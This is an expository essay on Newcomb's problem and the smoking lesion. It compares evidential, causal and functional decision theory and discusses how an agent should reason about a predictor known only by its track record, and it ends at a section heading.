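# Believing that one's choice is logically correlated with a predictor one cannot inspect

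## Newcomb's problem and the kinds of dependence

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure of the outcome. Suppose a checker you trust has inspected a predictor and vouches for its accuracy, but you have not seen how it works yourself. The predictor then announces that your next head movement matches the orbit of a certain asteroid. May you believe that the orbit depends on your movement, even though the movement cannot cause it?

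The natural answer is no, but many philosophers answer yes to a question with much the same structure, in which a box that may hold a million dollars replaces the asteroid. The physicist William Newcomb devised this question, known as Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969.

### The boxes and the lesion

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe Newcomb's problem in *Functional Decision Theory*. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor that got 99% of its similar past predictions right put the million in box B if and only if it predicted that the agent would leave box A behind. The predictor has already left. The agent can take only box B (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing).

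The argument for one-boxing is that people who one-box nearly always leave with $1,000,000, and people who two-box nearly always leave with $1,000. The argument for two-boxing is that box B is already full or empty, and in either case the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. If box B is full, the agent gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if it is empty, $1,000 instead of nothing.

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) states some conditions that many discussions leave unsaid. The predictor is physical and cannot see into the future. The agent has ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, because her earlier thinking could causally influence the prediction, which would defeat the point of the puzzle. Neal also assumes that the predictor's accuracy holds separately among people who take one box and among people who take both. Otherwise, in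 a group where 99 out of 100 people take both boxes, a predictor with no skill could be right 99% of the time by always forecasting two-boxing.

Newcomb's problem is usually discussed alongside the smoking lesion, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Brian Skyrms (1980). In an imaginary world, smoking is correlated with lung cancer but does not cause it. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal cancer, which only 1% of people without the lesion get. The agent does not know whether she has the lesion. She values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000. The usual verdict is that she should smoke, since refraining would deprive her of the pleasure without changing whether she has the lesion.

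The two problems have the same structure. Something the agent's act cannot affect determines whether she gets the million, and her act is strong evidence about it but causes only the extra thousand. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent must therefore either two-box and smoke or one-box and refrain. Yudkowsky and Soares deny this because of an idea of dependence that is central to the rest of the debate.

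### Three choice rules

Write *a* for an act, *s* for a state of the world (for instance, box B being full) and u(a, s) for the value of the outcome when the agent does *a* in state *s*. The three theories that matter here all have the agent choose the act with the highest expected utility:

U(a) = Σ Pₐ(s) × u(a, s)

The sum runs over the possible states, and Pₐ(s) is the probability that the agent gives to *s* on the supposition that she does *a*. The theories differ only in what they put in for Pₐ(s). Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, write the three versions in nearly this form:

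- Evidential decision theory (EDT): Pₐ(s) = P(s | a)
- Causal decision theory (CDT): Pₐ(s) = P(s | do(Act = a))
- Functional decision theory (FDT): Pₐ(s) = P(s | do(F = a))

The EDT version is the ordinary conditional probability of *s*, given the news that the agent has done *a*. The "do" in the other two versions comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal models. One draws a graph whose arrows show what influences what, sets one variable by hand, and recomputes everything downstream, leaving the rest unchanged. A CDT agent sets the variable for her physical act. An FDT agent's decision function is the mathematical function from beliefs, goals and observations to acts that her reasoning computes. She sets F, the output of that function, in a graph that has arrows for logical as well as causal influence.

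*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) credits Gibbard and Harper with showing that EDT and CDT differ exactly when conditional probabilities differ from the probabilities of subjunctive conditionals, such as "if I were to take both boxes, box B would be full". FDT also uses subjunctive conditionals, but the "if" clause is about the decision function's output, and the bodily act follows from that output.

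With the standard figures, an EDT agent values one-boxing at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and two-boxing at 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she one-boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the value of one-boxing, apparently by mistake, since they get $990,000 from the same probability a few pages later.

A CDT agent believes her choice has no causal effect on the contents of box B. She therefore assigns the same probability *p* to the box being full whether she supposes she takes one box or both, and for any value of *p*, the expected payoff of two-boxing is $1,000 higher.

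In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, the FDT agent's graph has arrows from F to both her act and the prediction. The probability of a full box is 0.99 when F is set to one-boxing and 0.01 when it is set to two-boxing. She gets the same figures as the EDT agent and also one-boxes.

EDT and FDT recommend different choices in the smoking lesion problem. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate the EDT agent's figures by renaming the variables of Newcomb's problem, which in effect assumes that smokers have the lesion and refrainers do not. The FDT agent's graph has an arrow from F to smoking but none from F to cancer, so her probability *q* of escaping cancer is the same whether or not she smokes, as it is for a CDT agent.

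| | One-box | Two-box | Refrain | Smoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| CDT | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | q × $1,000,000 | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| FDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | q × $1,000,000 | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

The smoking lesion is a poor test of EDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares admit. A population of EDT agents would contain no smokers, so an EDT agent would have no correlation to worry about. The story also requires the agent not to know what she enjoys. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers drop the case, but it is still a useful example of a correlation that nobody should act on.

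Most of the dispute does not depend on how accurate the predictor is. With accuracy R, one-boxing has the higher conditional expectation when R × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000, and Neal points out that this needs only R > 0.5005. Nozick presumed that everybody would two-box against a predictor that was right 60% of the time. Neal, who himself favours two-boxing in realistic cases, thinks that many people would still take one box. A CDT agent with the graph above two-boxes at any accuracy. The FDT agent's graph has an arrow from the decision function to the prediction that the CDT agent's graph lacks, and making the predictor more accurate does not add it.

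### Calculators in Paris and Tokyo

Yudkowsky and Soares explain that arrow with stories about calculators, which also help distinguish four relations that we ordinarily lump together as "depending."

When a scribe copies down whatever a calculator displays, what she writes depends causally on the display. If the display had been different, the light reaching her eyes would have been different, and so she would have written something different.

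The scribe's calculator and a calculator in Tokyo both happen to be pink. This is mere statistical correlation, since the calculator in Tokyo would still have been pink if the scribe had bought a green one. The correlation between smoking and cancer in the lesion story is less of a coincidence, because one lesion causes both, but it is no better a reason to change one's behaviour. Statisticians call this situation confounding, as Sjölander (2026) notes in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. He distinguishes the average utility among people who in fact smoke from the average that would result if an outside intervention made everyone smoke. In a confounded population, the two can differ widely.

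If two working calculators, far apart, each add 6288 and 1048, anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows it too. The displays match because the sum has only one value, not because one display causes the other. A match that holds because of a logical or mathematical fact is called a logical correlation. The inference from one display to the other is not quite certain, because a cosmic ray might disrupt one of the circuits.

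Yudkowsky and Soares use the term "subjunctive dependence" for the relation that explains this kind of match. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function, so both would behave differently if the function had a different output. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in the journal version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, add that the instances of a function agree for logical rather than causal reasons. Two calculators working out the same sum, for example, are connected only through the sum. Yudkowsky and Soares count causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence, because what a scribe writes when copying a calculator's output would also change if the output did.

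To carry this over to Newcomb's problem, they assume that the predictor builds a representation of the agent, such as a mental model, a page of notes or a computer simulation. An accurate representation gives the same answer as the agent's own reasoning, so in effect she has a twin inside the predictor. An imperfect one weakens the dependence but doesn't eliminate it. A lesion contains no model of the agent, which is why an FDT agent can one-box in Newcomb's problem and also smoke in the smoking lesion problem.

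Subjunctive dependence requires that something inside the predictor compute the agent's decision function. The statement of Newcomb's problem gives the predictor's 99% record and its rule for filling the box, but not its method. If the predictor has hidden workings, meaning that the agent cannot observe its method, she has to infer that anything inside it computes her decision function. Even when two systems are both open to inspection, it can be hard to settle whether they compute the same function.

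Yudkowsky and Soares argue, without relying on their own theory, that predictors and lesions differ even by the standards of a CDT agent. She would readily accept a binding commitment to one-box that took effect before the predictor made its prediction, but she would refuse a binding commitment not to smoke that took effect before the cancer spread.

A two-boxer can accept all of this argument. A commitment the agent makes before the prediction helps cause it, but a choice she makes afterwards does not. The argument shows that the prediction depends on what the agent was like when the predictor examined her, but it leaves open whether the prediction also depends on what she decides once the boxes are in front of her.

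An FDT agent also has to suppose something logically impossible when she considers an option she won't choose. If her decision function returns one-boxing for a given set of beliefs and observations, it does so necessarily, just as 6288 plus 1048 necessarily equals 7336. So when she asks what would happen if it returned two-boxing, she is supposing an impossibility. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible antecedent a counterpossible, and there is no agreed account of which counterpossibles are true. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of such an account the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT.

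They consider avoiding the impossible supposition by having the agent ask what would happen if she used some other function to decide. This does not help, because the predictor forecasts the function she really uses. She would have to imagine every predictor treating her real function as though it behaved like the substitute, which is the same impossible supposition. They argue in defence that people manage such reasoning anyway. For example, mathematicians work out what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction.

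The comparison suits an agent who has not yet worked out what she will do. It fits the FDT agent in Soares and Levinstein's own example less well, because she is almost certain that she will one-box and must still imagine two-boxing. They concede that FDT needs a theory of such conditionals and a theory of when two different procedures are similar enough to vary together, and that neither is complete yet.

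### Believing in a match and believing in dependence

An agent who faces a predictor may believe that the prediction matches her act, meaning that whatever she does, the predictor will very probably have forecast it. Or she may believe that the prediction depends on her choice, meaning that if she had chosen differently, the prediction would have been different. Casual descriptions of Newcomb's problem treat these two beliefs as one. The following cases show how they differ.

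An agent can use the predictor's record to test her belief that the prediction will match her choice. She can sort past episodes by whether the person took one box or both, and count how often the predictor was right in each group. With enough episodes, these counts are good evidence about the next one, provided that nothing she knows about herself distinguishes her from the people in the record.

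The belief in dependence cannot be inferred from the record in this way. Each entry holds one act and one prediction, such as "took both boxes, box B empty". It does not record what box B would have held if that person had taken only box B. One-boxers and two-boxers can agree on every entry and still give opposite answers about what the box would have held.

*Contingent Free Choice* (2019) describes how one-boxers and two-boxers differ, using the standard idea that "if she had done otherwise" refers to the closest possible world in which she does otherwise. For the one-boxer, if a person took one box, the closest world in which she takes both is one where the predictor foresaw this and left box B empty. For the two-boxer, if a person took both, the closest world in which she takes only one is one where box B is still empty and the predictor was wrong. Which conditional is true depends on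 how one assumes the possible worlds are arranged, and the predictor's record doesn't settle that. Yudkowsky and Soares find the two-boxer's arrangement absurd when the predictor is perfect, because she must then imagine an infallible predictor failing just when she changes her mind. The two-boxer can reply that asking about the effects of an act means holding the past fixed.

An experiment would not settle the dispute between CDT and FDT that the predictor's record leaves open. Suppose that an experimenter waits until the predictor has filled the boxes and then tosses a fair coin to decide whether each participant takes one box or two. The predictor will be right only about half the time, and the contents of box B will not change. A CDT agent will say that this settles the matter. An FDT agent will say that the coin replaced the participants' decision functions, so the experiment did not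 intervene on what she believes the prediction depends on. Both are right about the result, but they disagree about which intervention is relevant.

Sjölander considers an earlier intervention that changes people's decision theory, perhaps through education, before the predictor makes its prediction. The result depends on whether his causal diagram has an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction. A predictor that uses eye movements, body language or neural activity may detect the change and stay accurate, but one that uses only age, sex and education will miss it, and its accuracy may collapse. Both predictors could have the same record of 99% accuracy if nobody interfered with people's decision theories while that record was building up.

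Even a small effect of this kind matters. Sjölander compares a population that follows CDT with one that follows EDT, assuming that agents have accurate beliefs and that the predictor is good enough for EDT agents to one-box. He shows that the CDT population does better on average only when following CDT rather than EDT raises the chance of a two-boxing prediction by less than the ratio of the small prize to the large one. With the standard prizes that ratio is one in a thousand, so an increase of more than a tenth of a percentage point favours the EDT population. The effect he measures is still causal, running from the kind of agent someone is to a later prediction, so a CDT agent facing the boxes can accept his result and still take both.

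Formal work on these problems mostly takes the dependence as given. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) includes a "dependence function" in its definition of a decision problem, which maps the agent's policy onto the policies of the predictors and copies around her. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise give the FDT agent a finished graph. They write that Pearl has explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but that nobody has done the same for the other arrows an FDT agent needs. They call this gap perhaps the largest open problem in the study of their theory.

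The gap matters more for some agents than for others. An EDT agent can act on the belief that the prediction matches her choice, and a good track record may be all she needs. A CDT agent needs to know what her choice can cause, and it is enough for her to know that the boxes are filled before she chooses. An FDT agent who has seen only the same record must still decide whether the prediction depends on her decision function, and she needs some reason to think it does.

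## A predictor known only by its record

When Nozick presented Newcomb's problem in 1969, he asked the reader to imagine a being in whose predictions she has "enormous confidence". She has this confidence because the being has often predicted her choices correctly and, so far as she knows, has never got one wrong. It has also often correctly predicted what other people, many of them similar to her, would do when faced with the two boxes. Nozick added that one could tell a longer story, but that all this leads her to believe that the prediction about her will almost certainly be correct. He gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy and did not describe its method.

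She has evidence from other people who faced this decision and evidence about herself, mostly from other decisions. To use either to predict what she will find in box B, she has to assume that the new case is like the old ones.

### How accurate the predictor has to be

An EDT agent does not need much accuracy. Write M for the million, T for the thousand and R for the chance that the prediction is right. In these terms, she one-boxes above the threshold that Neal gives:

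R > 1/2 + T/(2M) = 0.5005.

The margin above one half is tiny because the sure prize is a thousandth of the uncertain one. If box A held $500,000, R would have to exceed 0.75.

Using a single R for both options assumes that the predictor is as good at spotting one-boxers as at spotting two-boxers. Nozick made this assumption in a footnote, where he took the being's correctness to be probabilistically independent of the agent's act. Without it there are two numbers to estimate. Let r₁ be the chance that the predictor forecasts one-boxing if the agent one-boxes, and r₂ the chance that it forecasts two-boxing if she two-boxes. An EDT agent then one-boxes when r₁ × M is greater than (1 − r₂) × M + T, or

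r₁ + r₂ > 1 + T/M = 1.001.

A predictor that ignores the player is as likely to forecast one-boxing for a two-boxer as for a one-boxer, so its r₁ and r₂ add up to 1. For an EDT agent to one-box, the sum only has to exceed 1.001.

### From a hundred correct predictions to the next

In Yudkowsky's essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, a predictor called Omega has been right on each of 100 observed occasions. How confident should the next player be that Omega has predicted their choice correctly?

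The answer depends on what she thought before she saw the record. Suppose that each prediction has the same unknown chance *p* of being right, and that she began with a uniform prior, which treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After 100 successes and no failures, her probability density for *p* is proportional to p¹⁰⁰, and her probability that the next prediction is right is the average value of *p*:

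∫p¹⁰¹ dp / ∫p¹⁰⁰ dp = (1/102) / (1/101) = 101/102 ≈ 0.990

This is an instance of Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) that the next trial succeeds after *s* successes in *n* trials. A hundred straight successes therefore support roughly the 99% accuracy that philosophers usually assume in the problem. With the same prior, however, the chance that the predictor also gets the next hundred all right is only 101/201, barely better than even, so a perfect run is much weaker evidence that the predictor is perfect than that its next prediction will be right.

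The calculation treats the agent as one more player like the first hundred. Suppose she has studied decision theory and five of the earlier players had too. Her estimate is 101/102 from the full record, but 6/7, or about 0.86, from those five entries alone. If none of the earlier players had studied it, she has no comparable entries, and her estimate is the prior's one half. Philosophers of probability call this the reference-class problem. The right group depends on what the predictor responds to, which she cannot see. The narrowest group doesn't help, because it contains only the agent herself, today, and has no entries.

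How she heard of this predictor also matters. In a comment on the blog post *Solving Newcomb's problem with (possibly non) expected utility theory* (2016), a reader called Manta described a computer program that makes two "super-intelligent beings" before each toss of a coin. One forecasts heads and the other tails. The program deletes the one that was wrong, and repeats. After 1,000 tosses it has two beings with flawless records, and they disagree about toss 1,001. Something similar can happen when many people guess and only the lucky ones get publicity. It would take about a million coin-guessers to expect one with 20 correct calls in a row, and about 10³⁰ to expect one with 100. This kind of selection therefore cannot explain Omega's record if the forecasts were independent and each was as hard as calling a coin.

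### A predictor that always forecasts two-boxing

The forecasts may not have been hard. Neal's predictor with no skill always forecasts two-boxing, so it is right 99% of the time if 990 of 1,000 players take both boxes. It also always leaves box B empty, so the ten one-boxers get nothing. Here r₁ is 0 and r₂ is 1. An EDT agent who knows how this predictor works expects nothing from one-boxing and $1,000 from two-boxing, so she takes both boxes.

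The philosopher Robert Stalnaker had such a predictor in mind when he first met the problem. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, quotes his recollection that two-boxing seemed obvious to him, and that 90% accuracy did not puzzle him because a predictor could safely forecast two-boxing for everyone. In a 2020 survey of philosophers cited in Wikipedia's article on *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% chose two boxes and 31.2% chose one. Forecasting two-boxing for all of them would be correct for about 56% of those who picked a side, which is above 0.5005, even though the forecasts would carry no information about any individual.

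In 1975, Isaac Levi distinguished the chance of a prediction given an act from the chance of an act given a prediction, in a paper reprinted as Levi (1978), *Newcomb's many problems*. "When this predictor forecasts two-boxing, people nearly always two-box" describes the chance of the act given the prediction. An EDT agent needs the chance of the prediction given her act, which the claim does not supply. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, accordingly write the predictor's accuracy as the probability of the prediction given the act. Fusco does the same and requires this probability to be high for every act the agent could perform, which rules out Stalnaker's predictor.

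The table compares two predictors facing 10,000 players, of whom 9,900 take both boxes and 100 take one.

| | Always forecasts two-boxing | Right about 99% of each group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 99% | 99% |
| Forecasts one-boxing, given that the player one-boxes | 0% | 99% |
| Forecasts two-boxing, given that the player two-boxes | 100% | 99% |
| Player one-boxes, given a forecast of one-boxing | No such forecasts | 50% |
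| Player two-boxes, given a forecast of two-boxing | 99% | 99.99% |

The predictor in the right-hand column fills box B 198 times, 99 for one-boxers and 99 for two-boxers. Someone who checked only its predictions of one-boxing would think it no better than a coin flip, but an EDT agent facing it should still one-box.

An agent who has the record but not the method is in a harder position. If she applies the uniform prior separately to each group of the same 1,000 players, including the ten one-boxers who got nothing, she estimates r₁ at 1/12 and r₂ at 991/992. One-boxing is then worth about $83,000 to her and two-boxing about $2,000, so she takes one box, although no one-boxer in the record got any money. With the two-boxers' entries unchanged, it would take nearly 500 one-boxers who got nothing to change her mind.

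The uniform prior causes this, because it gives no special weight to the possibility that the predictor never forecasts one-boxing. If she had initially given a probability of one half to everybody getting the same forecast of two-boxing, and kept the uniform priors for the other half of her credence, then after seeing the same record she would expect about $8 from one-boxing and would take both boxes. So even an EDT agent, who cares only about the match between act and prediction, needs some view of how the predictor might work.

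### An agent who knows her own reasons

Suppose the predictor has a better record, having been right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers, with plenty of each. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that an EDT agent must also take account of what she knows about herself, even though this record alone seems enough to decide on.

According to the *Preface to this edition* (2016), written for the reissue of Eells's book on the subject, Nozick framed the problem as a conflict between Richard Jeffrey's theory, a form of EDT, and the dominance principle. That principle favours an act that is better whatever the state of the world. Eells tried to show that the theory and the principle usually don't conflict when an agent applies Jeffrey's theory to everything she knows.

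Suppose, for example, that 100 of 200 players have a temperament that inclines them to one-box and the other 100 have one that inclines them to two-box. The predictor reads temperament perfectly and bases its predictions on nothing else. In each group, 99 people follow their temperament and one goes against it. The predictor is then right about 198 of the 200 players, and 99% of the time among both one-boxers and two-boxers. But the person with a one-boxing temperament who took both boxes left with $1,001,000, and the person with a two-boxing temperament who took one box left with nothing. A player who knows her own temperament therefore does better to take both boxes, whichever temperament she has.

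Once the player in this example knows her temperament, her act gives her no further evidence about box B, so temperament screens off the prediction from the act. Eells argues that an agent's beliefs and desires do the same in realistic cases, because whatever the predictor detected must influence her choice through her reasons, and she knows her reasons. If *q* is her probability that box B is full given those reasons, one-boxing is worth q × M and two-boxing is worth q × M + T, so an EDT agent two-boxes, as a CDT agent does. Philosophers call this the tickle defence because, in the smoking lesion problem, the lesion would produce an urge to smoke, or tickle, that the agent could notice before she lit a cigarette. Smoking would then give her no further evidence about the lesion.

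Nozick had seen the difficulty in 1969. In one of his examples, a man slightly prefers an academic career to an athlete's, and may have inherited a fatal disease along with a tendency to choose the academic life. Nozick admits in a footnote that the example is not fully satisfactory, since the man's preference should be as strong a sign of the tendency as his choice would be. Choosing the athlete's life despite that preference would therefore give him no evidence that he lacks the disease.

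Jeffrey reached a similar verdict through a condition he called ratifiability. An act is ratifiable if the agent, supposing that she has finally decided on it, would not expect to do better by performing a different act. If the predictor forecasts decisions with 99% accuracy, an agent who supposes that she has decided to one-box expects $990,000 from one-boxing and $991,000 from two-boxing. If she supposes that she has decided to two-box, she expects $11,000 from two-boxing and $10,000 from one-boxing. She expects more from two-boxing in both cases, so only two-boxing is ratifiable.

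This works only if the predictor forecasts the decision and not the movement that follows. If it also foresees slips of the hand, an agent who decided to one-box but took both boxes by mistake would have reason to think box B empty, which would reverse the comparison. In *Decision*, Jeffrey looked for a test in how an agent's probabilities change while she deliberates. An agent who thinks her act helps bring about a full box will grow more confident of the million as she leans towards one-boxing. If she instead thinks that a known temperament explains both her act and the box's contents, her confidence will stay the same whichever way she leans.

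The usual reply to the tickle defence is that a good predictor may know something about the agent that she does not. People are often wrong about why they act, and they change their minds for reasons they had not noticed. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* (2020) formalises this with a predictor that has collected all of an agent's data and possibly more. Her best choice depends strongly on how far she believes that the predictor knows more about her decision-making than she does. If she does not believe this, two-boxing is the only optimal choice.

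A record could support that belief if it included the right details. Suppose an observer asked every player, just before she chose, which way she was leaning and why. If the predictor was right even about the people who then did the opposite, their stated reasons do not screen off the prediction from their choices. A defender of Eells can answer that those people had further reasons they did not report, such as a taste for last-minute reversals. But the more reasons the defender adds, the less plausible it is that an ordinary agent knows them all while she is still deciding. The last thing the defender could add is the decision itself, which the agent knows only after deciding, when she no longer needs advice.

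### The causal theorist and the record

Suppose the record shows that the predictor was also right about people who know themselves well. A CDT agent still takes both boxes, because she considers only the causal effects of her choice. In Fusco's example, owning a Rolex is good evidence that you are rich, but buying one makes you poorer. If every Rolex owner on record had been rich, that would help you guess the next owner's wealth, but it would give you no reason to buy a Rolex. The CDT agent already accepts that the prediction and the choice are correlated, so more correct predictions only confirm what she believes.

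*What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) represents the problem as a Bayes net, a diagram in which the probability of each quantity depends on the quantities with arrows leading into it. In the paper's analysis, the arguments for one-boxing and two-boxing assume different nets connecting the choice and the prediction. A table of past acts and predictions does not reveal which net is correct, because the same frequencies can result from an arrow from act to prediction, an arrow from prediction to act, or a common source of both.

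A long record can still change what a CDT agent does if it makes her less certain about the causal facts. She might suspect, for example, that someone empties box B through a trapdoor when a player reaches for both boxes. If *c* is her probability that her choice causes the contents to match, one-boxing gains her c × M and costs her T, so she should one-box once *c* exceeds one in a thousand. Suspecting that the predictor's knowledge comes from the future would have the same effect. *Decision and foreknowledge* uses "foreknowledge" for knowledge of future events that those events cause, so a predictor with foreknowledge of her choice would be right because of that choice. In both cases she one-boxes because she thinks her act may be a cause, not because she has come to believe that a prediction she cannot affect depends on her choice.

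One-boxers point out that, in the predictor's record, the people who took one box ended up rich. Two-boxers answer with what Ahmed calls the opportunity defence: the two-boxers who made a thousand never had the opportunity to make more. Ahmed argues that this defence conflicts with a common view of Frankfurt cases, in which a person acts on her own initiative but a bystander would have made her do the same thing if she had shown signs of doing otherwise. Advocates of these cases usually claim that such a person has no opportunity to do otherwise, and Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this must give up the defence.

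Two-boxing can be defended without the causal dominance principle. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, offer counterexamples to that principle and conclude that it is false. They still recommend taking both boxes, based on a different principle that links rational choice to guidance and to an act's actual value.

### A predictor that never errs

Some people who would two-box against a 99% accurate predictor change their minds when the predictor is infallible. Nozick observed in 1969 that one naturally argues for taking only box B in that case, but he questioned whether going from near certainty to certainty could make such a difference. Newcomb himself would have taken only box B, according to Benford, who worked with him and remembers him asking why one would fight a God-like being (2009, in an earlier version of *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*). Philosophers have discussed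 the case separately at least since *Newcomb's perfect predictor* (Hubin and Ross, 1985).

One-boxing is attractive if the predictor cannot be wrong, because nobody will ever leave with $1,001,000 or with nothing. The agent knows that she will get either a million or a thousand, and the argument for two-boxing seems to rely on comparisons with outcomes that will never happen.

*Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* (Ahmed 2015) argues that it is irrational to treat an infallible predictor as a special case, where "infallible" means that the prediction is certain to be actually correct. The expected values support this. When R rises from 0.99 to 1, the EDT agent's value for one-boxing rises from $990,000 to $1,000,000, but she was already one-boxing. The CDT agent still expects $1,000 more from taking both boxes. If the predictor was wrong only once in a million times, making it infallible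 changes each of the EDT agent's figures by $1. It is hard to see why so small a change should persuade someone to one-box if they were willing to take both boxes when, by EDT's calculation, that meant giving up nearly $1,000,000.

Ahmed also attributes the intuition to a well-documented cognitive illusion. People often value an increase in probability from near certainty to certainty far more than an equal increase elsewhere. This pattern is known from the choices between gambles that Maurice Allais discussed in a 1953 paper, which Ahmed cites.

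"Infallible" can also mean something stronger. Ghislain Fourny's *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* defines perfect prediction as being right in all possible worlds, so that if the agent had chosen differently, the prediction would have been different too. On this definition the prediction depends on the choice, and one-boxing follows. But an agent who has only a record cannot learn that a predictor is infallible in this sense, because every entry comes from the actual world. She cannot even become certain that it is infallible in Ahmed's weaker sense. After *n* successes, the rule of succession gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next prediction will be correct, which is below 1 for any *n*. Fourny notes that his theory requires only that agents believe others predict them correctly in all possible worlds, even if the belief is false. That may explain what such agents do, but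 it does not establish whether they ought to hold the belief.

Others have concluded that the problem itself is flawed. J. L. Mackie held that the paradoxical situation, as its inventors intended it, "simply cannot occur". Coelho (2025), in *Against Newcomb*, adopts this view and adds that anyone who thinks she is in Newcomb's problem should reconsider. One worry behind such views is that an infallible predictor leaves the agent only one thing she can do. Pruss (2010), in *Causal decision theory and determinism*, shows how this would disrupt a CDT agent's calculation. Suppose determinism is true and K describes everything causally upstream of her choice. K is then incompatible with one of her two options, so the expected utility of that option given K is undefined, because it would be conditional on something impossible.

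### The laws of nature in the predictor's place

A deterministic physics would be a perfect predictor of this kind. Its forecasts would match what people do by the definition of deterministic laws, so nobody would need a record to establish the match. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) uses this, building on cases by Ahmed, to pose a dilemma for causal decision theory.

Let D be the claim that a particular deterministic theory gives the true laws of nature, and suppose that the agent's evidence makes D more likely than not. She can raise her hand or keep it down. In "Betting on the laws", raising her hand endorses D and keeping it down denies D. She cares only about endorsing truths and denying falsehoods, so it seems obvious that she should raise it.

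"Newcomb on the past" defines H as the claim that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that an agent raises her hand now. She gets a large prize M if H is true, and a small prize T if she keeps her hand down.

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | M | 0 |
| Keep hand down | M + T | T |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with raising her hand corresponding to one-boxing. She cannot affect what the world was like in 1900, so a causal theorist should tell her to keep her hand down.

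Elga proves that no theory of a very broad class can give both answers. The class contains every theory that values an option by its expected value on the supposition that the agent takes it, including EDT and the standard versions of CDT. The proof uses the fact that if D is true, H is true exactly when she raises her hand. The argument is short:

- Betting on the laws requires that D, supposing she raises her hand, be more probable than not-D, supposing she keeps it down.
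- Newcomb on the past requires that H be no more probable supposing she raises her hand than supposing she keeps it down. Otherwise a large enough M would make raising it the better option.
- Supposing she raises her hand, D brings H with it, so D is at most as probable as H.
- Supposing she keeps it down, H rules out D, so H is at most as probable as not-D.

The last three requirements together imply that the probability of D, supposing she raises her hand, is at most the probability of not-D, supposing she keeps it down, which contradicts the first requirement. Elga also shows that an agent who holds both H and D fixed when considering her options cannot give D a probability above one half. An agent who treats both the past and the laws as independent of her choice therefore cannot be confident of any deterministic physics.

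McNamara (2024), in *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism*, attributes the problem to the standard theory of counterfactuals. If the laws are deterministic and the agent had chosen differently, either something would have violated the laws or the distant past would have been different. Every response to Elga's dilemma has to give something up here. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, argue that the usual method of evaluating such counterfactuals too readily allows violations of the laws when an agent imagines acting otherwise. They keep CDT and change the method. Boris Kment, in *Decision, causality, and predetermination*, proposes that the agent evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts her decision does not affect. Elga lists this among the proposals on which she should raise her hand in Newcomb on the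 past, because if D is true, raising it is compatible with the past only if H is true.

Fusco keeps both of the causal theorist's answers. She accepts Elga's algebra but denies that the agent must use the same probabilities in both problems when she acts. An agent who starts to do something becomes more confident that she will do it, and so more confident that an accurate predictor foresaw it. This can change what she expects from each option.

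Fusco illustrates this with a woman who lives in Hoboken, New Jersey, and can take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor left $10 in Hoboken if it forecast that she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it forecast that she would go. She starts out 75% confident that she will stay and that the predictor foresaw it, so staying is worth $7.50 to her and going is worth $3.75. But if she boards the bus anyway, she grows more confident of ending up in Secaucus as she travels, and once that confidence passes 40%, going looks better. On arrival she is sure that she chose well, as she would have been if she had stayed.

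Fusco then gives her a Newcomb problem with the same two options. A predictor put $20 in her bank account if it forecast that she would stay, and there is $5 in a transparent box in Secaucus. Going is better by $5 whatever she believes about the forecast. So she can start from the same probabilities in both problems, yet stay in the earlier one and go in this one. By the time she acts, her probabilities in the two problems differ, so Elga's proof does not apply to her.

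Elga's defender may insist that the agent face both of Elga's problems at once. Fusco replies that this is a new problem, with the prizes added together. If the small Newcomb prize is $1,000 and the bet on the laws pays $2,000, keeping her hand down no longer dominates, and a CDT agent can raise it consistently with CDT. If the bet pays only $100, she keeps her hand down as before.

This answer is attractive, but it requires the agent to have probabilities for her own present acts and to be able to shift them at will. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, denies that she has them. On his view, she is in no position to predict what she will do while she is still deciding. Fusco's account is also permissive, in that it explains how a CDT agent may come to bet on a theory she believes, whereas Elga asked whether she is rationally required to.

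Fusco argues that the agent can decide what to do without knowing whether the past or the laws would have been different if the agent had acted otherwise, and she leaves that question open. As the agent raises her hand, she becomes more confident that the state of the world in 1900 was one that led to her raising it, but she still believes that nothing she does now makes any difference to 1900.

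## Predictors that use nationality, past choices or a model of the agent

Suppose several predictors were each right about 99% of the people who took one box and 99% of the people who took both, and the agent learns how each predictor works. A CDT agent takes both boxes against all of them, because her choice causes none of the forecasts. An FDT agent's choice depends on the predictor's method, and philosophers disagree about whether it should.

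### Scots, the English and a green box

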